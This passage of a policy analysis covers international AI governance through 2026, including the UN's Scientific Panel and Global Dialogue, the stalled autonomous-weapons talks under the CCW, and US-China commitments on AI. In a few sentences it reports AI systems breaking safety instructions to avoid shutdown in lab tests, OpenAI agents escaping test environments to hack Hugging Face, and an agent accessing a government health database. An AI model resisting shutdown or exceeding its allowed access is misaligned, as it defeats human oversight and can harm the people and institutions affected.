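Negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica took until August 2025 to turn the compact's commitment into working institutions. The drafts became narrower over that time. In June, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, negotiators explicitly limited the text to non-military AI. The June draft also provided for consultations on a further resolution on AI governance, which might have led to more substantial rules. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that this provision had been removed by 17 July.

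Governments also disagreed over the Scientific Panel's independence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed operating principles, so they settled for a vague text.

The UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote on 26 August. The resolution created a Scientific Panel of 40 experts, who serve three-year terms, review existing research and publish an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It also created the Global Dialogue, which meets for up to two days a year to discuss cooperation and share best practices. Each meeting ends with a summary by its two co-chairs,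 which governments do not have to negotiate or sign.

The text sets meeting places for 2026 and 2027 and a process for choosing experts, but it places no duty on any state or company to make AI safer. The secretariat has to work within existing resources, and other support depends on voluntary contributions.

### The American objection

The second Trump administration, then seven months into its term, did not force a vote when the Assembly adopted this resolution. Its tone soon hardened, beginning with Kratsios's speech to the Security Council that September. In February 2026, when the Assembly was due to appoint the Scientific Panel's members, the American delegation requested a recorded vote.

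The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the vote to appoint the panel as 117 in favour and two against, the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine said it supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, whom its delegate accused of a possible conflict of interest. Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. Another 72 members did not take part, so the vote is stronger evidence that the United States was isolated than that support for the panel was universal.

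The American delegate called the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Neither body can regulate anything, so this was an inaccurate description of the resolution. Her objection makes more sense as a worry about what such bodies might lead to.

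Eight days later, at the New Delhi summit, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). He also complained that the Global Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear" (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

The administration is still open to some international cooperation. In June a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), American officials were talking to allies about responses to certain national security threats. The administration seems to object more to standing institutions with universal membership than to cooperation in general.

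China is more supportive of the UN. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supported discussions within the UN framework about creating an international institution to govern AI. But when the Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel, the Chinese delegate urged the experts to treat capacity-building as a "core issue"; safety was not China's main request. China has also founded its own AI organisation outside the UN system. It is hard to know how much authority China would accept from a UN institution, because American opposition means China does not have to decide.

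### The Scientific Panel's first report

The Scientific Panel includes two American and two Chinese members, the most that the resolution allows for any nationality. Much of its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, is about economic effects, human rights and unequal access. The panel also warned that reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous AI were lacking, and that there were no scientific guarantees that AI agents would not violate their instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems had already broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

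Several of the report's findings are relevant to the missing mandate. The companies that build frontier AI also design most of the safety evaluations, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Developers set their own risk thresholds without external verification. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

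The experts described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time it is clear it may be too late to act. They took this idea from the *International AI Safety Report*, whose chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the Scientific Panel. The science was therefore not very new, but the Scientific Panel adds political standing because its authority comes from the General Assembly rather than from the governments that met at Bletchley. Chinese state media gave some prominence to Bengio's warning that science cannot currently rule out catastrophic harm from more capable AI; Xinhua included it in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

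The report's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The mandate excludes military AI, and the experts concluded that it therefore also excludes chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military domain. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, which threatens the independence that governments wanted, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article.

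An annual report may also be too slow to keep up with AI progress. According to the Scientific Panel, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be very hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Thematic briefs published between the annual reports partly address this. By September, the experts had used one to describe a July 2026 incident in which a group of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

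At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait", as UN News (2026) reported.

### The first Global Dialogue

Five days after the report appeared, the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants on 6 and 7 July, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts the number of participants at more than 4,200. With 163 countries represented, well over half of the 118 that had been in none of the seven earlier initiatives must have sent someone. The Scientific Panel's report repeats the figure of 118 for countries "not engaged in major AI governance discussions", a description that is now out of date.

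The United States took part at working level, sending a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who emphasised adoption and economic growth.

Wider participation also meant a different agenda. The organisers had received over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. This is understandable, because few governments have a frontier AI developer to regulate and many have populations with little access to AI. But it suggests that a forum where every state has an equal voice may not prioritise the dangers of advanced AI.

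The legal analysis in EJIL: Talk! looked for common ground in the delegations' statements and judged access to the technology the theme most likely to produce commitments. It found no common ground on human rights, which the European Union and Australia emphasised but the statement by China and the G77, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention. The statements also offered little on where governments could ensure that AI did not threaten peace and security.

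The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, issued an 18-page summary on 8 September. It recorded broad support for closing gaps in access and protecting children. However, the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that the co-chairs still saw differences over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which leaves most of the subject unresolved.

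### September 2026 and the second Global Dialogue

The Security Council came closer to discussing the gap. On 23 September, France, which held the Council's presidency, convened ministers to discuss the risks of frontier AI. The Council had debated AI before, but this was its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics.

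France argued that the subject falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security, because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The United States had told the UN in February to concentrate on peace and security, and France's argument addressed that position. Kratsios was not persuaded and warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation describes China as responding from the opposite position. Either country could veto a binding rule in the Council.

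Earlier in the summer, experts at a dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarised doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. The two countries then agreed on an incident channel, but they negotiated it directly, not through the UN.

The second Global Dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Its task is harder than the first one's. The co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when the General Assembly may decide whether the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel should continue. The Global Dialogue has no meeting scheduled after May, and its most prominent advocate, Guterres, finishes his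 term in December 2026.

### How much of the gap is left

| Function | End of 2021 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | No regular UN assessment of AI | Scientific Panel, with members appointed until February 2029 |
| Universal forum | None | Global Dialogue, with one more meeting scheduled |
| Safety rules for advanced AI | None | None |
| Monitoring | None | None |
| Enforcement | None | None |
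| Military uses | CCW talks on autonomous weapons | Outside the mandates of both new bodies |

The Scientific Panel's mandate is to analyse existing research and does not include monitoring. The Panel cannot inspect a laboratory, require a company to answer questions or order a test. It could describe the Hugging Face incident in a brief afterwards, but its experts had no right to be told about the incident.

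Excluding military uses is awkward because the same model can write commercial software and help plan a cyberattack. But governments probably would not have agreed without this limit. The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024 had it too, and governments would have been reluctant to let a UN panel study their military secrets.

### Does a forum without powers matter?

Supporters of the Global Dialogue point first to legitimacy. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the UN's advantage is that it brings all countries together on formally equal terms, along with companies and civil society. Rules written by a few rich countries would be harder to defend in the rest of the world, where people will also use AI and suffer from its failures. Some experts at the summer dialogue saw Geneva as the first real opportunity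 for governments in the global South to shape AI governance. One suggested that the UN could coordinate existing institutions without creating new frameworks.

Shared evidence can also help governments agree on binding rules. The UN's climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, and governments agreed a framework convention on climate change two years later. Arms control offers a more direct precedent. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Other countries negotiated changes, the General Assembly endorsed the result in June 1968, and most of the world eventually joined. Because a forum already existed, the two rivals could turn their agreement into a wider treaty fairly quickly.

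Critics can reply that emissions rose for decades after the climate convention, and that AI leaves less time. The Scientific Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continues, by the time diplomats meet in May 2027 the systems will be able to handle tasks roughly three to six times as long as they could when diplomats met in Geneva. A forum with 193 members also tends to agree only on what its least willing members will accept, as the Center on International Cooperation concedes. Governments may also treat attendance as a substitute for action.

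The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also supports the critics' case. The superpowers brought their draft to the committee in Geneva because both already wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, an aim that had not come from the committee. The Global Dialogue could similarly take up an American-Chinese agreement on AI, and little is needed to keep it available for that purpose. But it cannot produce such an agreement while the United States opposes global governance of AI in principle.

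## Why is there no UN treaty on autonomous weapons?

Both of the UN's new AI bodies exclude military uses, so the main UN talks on limiting military AI are still those on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2020 and 2021, these talks were the only UN process in which the United States, China and Russia all discussed limits on AI. The talks began in 2014, and more than 12 years later states have neither a treaty nor a clear mandate to negotiate one.

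There is no treaty mainly because the CCW works by consensus, and the United States and Russia do not want one. China has said it would support a ban, but only on a class of weapons so narrowly defined that probably no army wants them. Most other governments want binding rules, but so far they have sought them mainly in the CCW, where any opponent can block them.

### How the CCW works

The CCW dates from 1980, and its rules about particular weapons are in five protocols. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and munitions left behind after a war. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. A treaty on autonomous weapons under the CCW would probably be a sixth protocol.

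The convention's 128 parties, which include the United States, China and Russia, meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years. They need consensus both to start negotiating a protocol and to adopt its text. Each government can then decide whether to join, so a state that dislikes a protocol could let the others adopt it and stay outside. But by blocking it, the state avoids the political pressure it would face for rejecting a widely accepted rule.

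Consensus has not always prevented bans. In 1995 the parties adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before such weapons were common. The United States dropped its opposition to a ban that year, and all three powers eventually joined. However, armies could give up blinding lasers and keep the lasers they used for aiming and measuring distance. Autonomy is much harder to separate from the rest of an arsenal because engineers can add it to almost any weapon. The CCW's parties have not adopted a new protocol since 2003.

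### Eleven principles

The talks began with three years of informal meetings. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all parties despite its name. The group drew up ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction, in 2019. The CCW's parties endorsed all eleven that November.

The first principle is that international humanitarian law, the body of law on how wars may be fought, applies fully to autonomous weapons. The second is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Others concern the legal review of new weapons, protection against hacking, the danger of terrorists acquiring the technology, and risk assessment during design and testing. The principles also state that the technology should not be described as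 if it were human, and that the CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the issue.

On the five-part test, the principles do a little better than the G20's safety clause. They refer to states' obligations, so there is a party. The clearest act is the legal review, in which a state developing or acquiring a new weapon determines whether international law would prohibit its use. But China and Russia already had this duty under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and the United States, which never ratified the protocol, conducts reviews under its own policy. The principles have no date, no threshold and no penalty for a breach. States don't have to report on what they have done, though some governments later volunteered comments on how they apply the principles.

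That makes two parts out of five. The principles established that the three powers accept human responsibility for the use of force, but not how much control a human must have over a particular attack. Governments have argued about that question ever since.

### What governments wanted in 2021

The United States argued that existing law was enough if states applied it carefully. That law already requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive harm to civilians, whatever the weapon. American officials added that autonomy could make attacks more precise. Since 2012, Pentagon policy has required that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves room to argue about what is appropriate. In December 2021 the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct, and its Political Declaration of 2023 was also non-binding.

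Russia also considered existing law sufficient but showed less interest in new texts of any kind. It argued that the weapons had no agreed definition and, in the early years, that no working examples existed.

China's position was the most unusual. In April 2018 its delegation said that it wanted a protocol to ban the *use* of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which left out their development. A Chinese paper that month listed five basic characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

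- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough of a payload to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop it once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

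A weapon apparently has to have all five characteristics to meet China's definition. A drone that searches an area for enemy radars and attacks whichever it finds is autonomous in the usual sense, because it selects its own targets, but it falls outside the definition if its operator can call it back. The definition also excludes any weapon that can distinguish military targets from civilian ones, and any whose software stays fixed after it leaves the factory. It covers only weapons that attack indiscriminately, which the laws of war already forbid, and that their own side cannot switch off. China could accept a ban on these without giving up any weapon it would plausibly want. In 2022 China put these weapons in an "unacceptable" category and proposed an "acceptable" one for highly autonomous weapons that stay under human control.

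China also submitted a position paper on military AI in general to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. The paper urges countries, "especially major countries", to use military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. It says they should avoid immature technologies that could have serious consequences, keep weapons under human control and hold humans ultimately responsible. It also opposes using AI to pursue hegemony, something China regularly accuses the United States of seeking.

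The paper was an early statement by a major power on the military use of AI as a whole, and its warning about immature technology is relevant to AI safety. But it makes recommendations to all countries and does not commit China to stopping, delaying or disclosing any programme of its own. The paper contains at most one element of the five-part test, a vaguely described act.

A large group of states, including Austria, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand, wanted a treaty. Many of them favoured the two-part approach that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) set out in May 2021. States would ban both autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those aimed at people. They would restrict the rest by limiting their targets and where and how long they operate, and by requiring human supervision.

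States could not reconcile these positions at the Sixth Review Conference, held from 13 to 17 December 2021. Guterres had asked the conference for "an ambitious plan" to restrict some autonomous weapons. Russia, India and the United States were among those that resisted a treaty, and the conference agreed only to give the experts ten more days of meetings in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

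### What a majority can do in the General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty then took the issue to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution on autonomous weapons for the first time in November 2023. The resolution stressed that the problem was urgent and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The United Nations (2023) reported that even this needed 11 separate votes on particular provisions, and that Russia complained the text was an attempt to undermine what states had created under the CCW.

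A second resolution, in December 2024, created a new UN forum for discussing the weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The talks took place in New York the following May. They were open to all states for the first time (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024), so countries that had never joined the CCW could take part.

The Netherlands and South Korea, which began the REAIM conferences, sponsored a separate series of resolutions on military AI as a whole. The resolutions cover weapons that choose targets as well as uses such as intelligence analysis and decision support.

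| Vote | Subject | For–against–abstaining | US | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 (committee) | Autonomous weapons | 164–5–8 | For | Abstained | Against |
| Dec 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166–3–15 | For | Not against | Against |
| Dec 2024 | Military AI | 159–2–5 | For | Not against | Against |
| Dec 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Dec 2025 | Military AI | 167–5–5 | Against | For | Against |
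| Dec 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 | Against | Not against | Against |

The biggest change is in the American votes. The Biden administration supported resolutions on both subjects, while the second Trump administration opposed them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation as warning that the 2025 resolution on military AI could be the start of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. The resolution only arranged for states to exchange views in Geneva, and the American objection, as with the UN's Scientific Panel, was to where the discussion might lead.

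The third resolution of 2025, a new one, demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists nine states that voted against it, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France. China was the only permanent member of the Security Council that did not vote against it. Just over a year earlier, Xi and Biden had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the American vote probably reflected dislike of the forum or the word "demanded" more than a wish to automate those decisions.

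In October 2026 the annual resolution on autonomous weapons won 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The number has hardly changed since 2023. The votes show what most governments are willing to say in public, but the resolutions do not restrict anyone's weapons, and many governments that support them have not called for a treaty. The 2025 text asked the CCW's parties to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations", which sent the matter back to a forum where decisions can be vetoed.

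### The expert group finishes its text

In October 2023, Guterres and the president of the ICRC jointly called for new international law. Guterres wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2023). A month later, the CCW's parties gave their experts the smaller task of agreeing on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the mandate quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts would in effect write parts of a possible treaty without deciding whether it would be one.

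The Dutch chair of the group produced a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states had taken that view by August 2026, including 66 parties to the CCW. Those 66 are slightly more than half of the convention's members.

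The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister called this an important step in regulating the weapons. But reaching consensus meant weakening the text. Before the last session, the Belgian delegation had warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) calls the final report "heavily watered-down" and blames both countries.

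Türkiye, a major exporter of armed drones, also resisted a treaty. According to a United Nations transcript, it said at the close of the talks that references to control and human judgment created no new legal standards, and that the group's work should not serve as a step towards binding law. Türkiye joined the consensus at that meeting but rejected the purpose for which many other states wanted it.

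### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. On the first morning, Russia refused to approve the agenda because of a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. According to Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, the conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and had to work informally all week (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Under a consensus rule, a state can hold up talks on one subject because of a dispute about another.

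On autonomous weapons, the proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority supported it early in the week, and a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. Seven countries led the effort, as Jurist reports: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Løvold followed the wording as it changed:

| Time | What the draft mandate provided for |
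|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | All operative parts in square brackets, meaning not agreed; "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiating a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | First a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts that would presumably be a protocol, then the same without the presumption |
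| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborating" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

A protocol under the CCW would have been a treaty, but an "instrument" can be anything from a treaty to a list of good practices. Without "prohibitions and restrictions", the mandate no longer indicates that the instrument should limit any weapon. "Elaborate" implies only that governments will work on a text, whereas "negotiate" had implied that they intended to reach and adopt an agreement.

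Supporters had already given up their demand for a treaty by the time Russia made its last objections. The 2:00 draft would have allowed a non-binding outcome, but Russia reportedly still rejected both the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". According to Løvold, delegates heard in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

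The American role was clear over the week as a whole, but less so in the final hours. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also names the United States among the states that opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Because the majority made its concessions on Friday night to win over both powers, the United States never had to block a mandate by itself, and it is impossible to tell whether it would have.

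According to Jurist, the final document gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus. The parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and any one of them can object to either choice.

Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called it "an empty agreement". The history of the mandates gives some support to Switzerland's view. In 2021 the experts' task was to elaborate "possible measures", in 2023 it was to formulate "elements of an instrument", and now it is to elaborate an instrument. But those two changes took five years. Unlike many texts on AI, the new mandate has a deadline, but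 it is for finishing a draft rather than for limiting a weapon.

### China's part

The final bargaining took place in private, so China's role is harder to establish. CNA's *AI arms safety* (2026) attributes the opposition to the United States, Russia and Israel. Neither Løvold nor Jurist names China as an objector. China accepted the final mandate, since consensus means that no state objected. There is no sign that it pushed for a stronger one, although it has said since 2018 that it wants a protocol.

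China's general statements fit almost any position. In a paper for the CCW's 2025 meeting, China (2025) called for a comprehensive review of the convention and for making it more universal and effective. An official text in China Daily supports stronger legal mechanisms for conventional arms control, provided they balance humanitarian concerns against "the legitimate security needs of all countries".

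China may be comfortable with a negotiation, because it could insist on its narrow definition and block any other. Or it may not want a negotiation but can leave the objections to Russia and the United States, and so avoid opposing a cause that is popular with developing countries. The General Assembly votes make the second explanation somewhat more likely. In December 2025, China abstained on a resolution that looked forward to negotiations within the CCW. It would have had a veto there, so if it had wanted those negotiations, it could have voted for the resolution at no risk.

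China therefore deserves less of the blame for the result in Geneva than the United States and Russia. But its support for a ban is not much use to those who want one. Even if those two countries dropped their objections, negotiators would still have to deal with China's definition, which covers hardly any weapons.

### Would a treaty outside the CCW do better?

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons must now pursue rules elsewhere. There are two precedents, in which governments that wanted a ban negotiated one without giving other governments a veto. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their protocol on mines but could not agree on a ban, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate one separately. They produced the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997. Ten years later Norway did the same for cluster munitions, and this "Oslo Process" produced a treaty in 2008.

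According to Jurist, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. That is easily enough states to begin negotiations. Rauf expects any negotiations to depend on whether the CCW's work in 2027 and 2028 produces something meaningful and, if it does not, whether the majority is willing to act anyway.

The main military powers would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons. The United States, China and Russia have not joined the Mine Ban Treaty or the cluster munitions treaty. Russia has used both kinds of weapon in Ukraine, and the United States has supplied both to Ukraine. In 2025, five European countries near Russia, including Poland and Finland, decided to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Countries that feel threatened may be just as unwilling to give up autonomous weapons, and Poland abstained on the General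 Assembly's resolution on them that year.

The war in Ukraine has also made the technology more valuable. Deen quotes the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, calling drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation". Humans still steer many of these drones, so not all the casualties they cause are evidence about autonomous weapons. But radio jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, which gives both armies a strong reason to let the drone finish the attack by itself.

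Supporters answer that a treaty can influence states that never join it. The last American manufacturer of cluster bombs announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, partly because it had become difficult to get approval for foreign sales. A ban on autonomous weapons could similarly affect which products companies develop and which weapons allies allow on their territory. This influence works slowly, and the war in Ukraine has shown that it can fail when a government badly wants the weapon.

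The General Assembly is a third route, because a majority there can also adopt a treaty text and open it for signature. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers exports of conventional weapons, at a UN conference that required consensus. The Assembly adopted the same text by vote a few days later. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it, but never ratified it, and announced in 2019 that it did not intend to become a party. China abstained but joined in 2020.

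The major powers take part in the CCW but have accepted no limits there, which weakens the argument for preferring it to a separate treaty. So far they have agreed only to principles that mostly restate existing law and to a series of mandates to keep talking. If the next two years produce no more than that, supporters of a separate treaty would lose little by pursuing one, and it would at least contain prohibitions for the states that joined. It would not be an agreement between the United States and China. The history of the Arms Trade Treaty suggests that China might join late, after other states had negotiated the treaty and if its definition of autonomous weapons suited China, while American membership would depend on who was president and on the Senate.

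## What have the US and China promised each other?

On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed the previous day in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. China does not appear to have confirmed this. When Bessent spoke, delegates in Geneva were still negotiating a mandate on autonomous weapons.

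In 2021 the two countries had no agreement on AI and no official dialogue about AI safety. Since then both governments have published two short commitments: that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the two countries will set up a channel for AI incidents. The Shenzhen understanding would be a third if China accepts Bessent's account. None of the three limits what AI systems either country may build.

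### What experts proposed in 2021

Most of these ideas were already being discussed in 2021. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress and chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published its final report that March. The commission urged the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek similar commitments from China and Russia. The commissioners accepted that nobody could verify such pledges, but thought they could still be stabilising. They opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they expected that China and Russia would not keep any promise to comply. Presumably they had more hope for the nuclear pledge because no government has much reason to let a machine start a nuclear war.

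Two months earlier, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had published a longer list of confidence-building measures in *AI and International Stability*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Some measures required only talks, such as unofficial dialogues and exchanges on how to test military AI. Others were rules for how rivals' autonomous ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, like those the Incidents at Sea Agreement set for human crews. Rivals could also mark these vehicles so that others would recognise them, and keep them out of sensitive areas. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested strict human control over nuclear launch decisions and a ban on uncrewed platforms for launching nuclear weapons.

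The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had meanwhile been running a Track II dialogue since 2019. In such dialogues, experts and former officials from rival countries talk without speaking for their governments. Its leaders, the retired American general John Allen and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, described it in the magazine *Noema* in December 2020. The participants discussed which targets and data should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons, and how much human oversight the weapons needed. This was the closest the two countries came to discussing limits at the time, but neither government was obliged to act on it.

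### Talks under Biden

At their summit in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold official talks on the risks of advanced AI. Both governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks earlier. A few days before the summit, the *South China Morning Post* reported that the presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones and in the control of nuclear warheads, but they announced no such ban.

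The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese one. American officials said beforehand that they did not expect a joint result and that US technology policy was not up for negotiation.

Afterwards, the Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another round. They discussed one that August, when Biden's national security adviser visited Beijing, but it does not appear to have taken place before Biden left office.

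The Lima statement came out of Biden's last meeting as president with Xi, in Peru on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders also said militaries should develop AI prudently and responsibly.

This was roughly what the American commission had asked for three and a half years earlier. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar pledge in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. Russia has not joined them.

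However, the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the three Western powers had promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. If an AI system wrongly reported an incoming attack and a president had ten minutes to respond, both countries would still be honouring the statement as long as a human made the decision.

The second Trump administration does not appear to have repudiated the Lima statement, but in December 2025 it voted against the General Assembly's resolution on human control of nuclear command systems.

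### The deal in Washington

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Beijing summit led to a new trade council, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The agreement on AI came in September.

By then, AI safety was a prominent political issue in the United States. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes the weeks before the Washington summit. A researcher, Jacob Coxon, had publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and the heads of several companies had called for stricter regulation. Trump dismissed the fears as a conspiracy to help China win the AI race, while Chinese officials and state-backed media called warnings from Anthropic's chief executive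 fearmongering intended to help the United States.

Even so, both governments were willing to talk. At a meeting with Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the talks left out export controls on chips, the subject most likely to have stopped them. China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the two countries' first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

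Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. On the final day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that it seemed to have produced nothing formal on AI. Late that night the White House published its account of the results in a *Fact Sheet* (2026), and China published its own the next day. According to Caixin's *中美达成八点成果共识 同意建立人工智能事件的沟通渠道* (2026), the visit produced eight points of consensus, including a channel for AI incidents.

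The two governments did not issue a single joint text. Their wording, which ChinaTechNews quotes, is nearly parallel:

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed on their "establishment" |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
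| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
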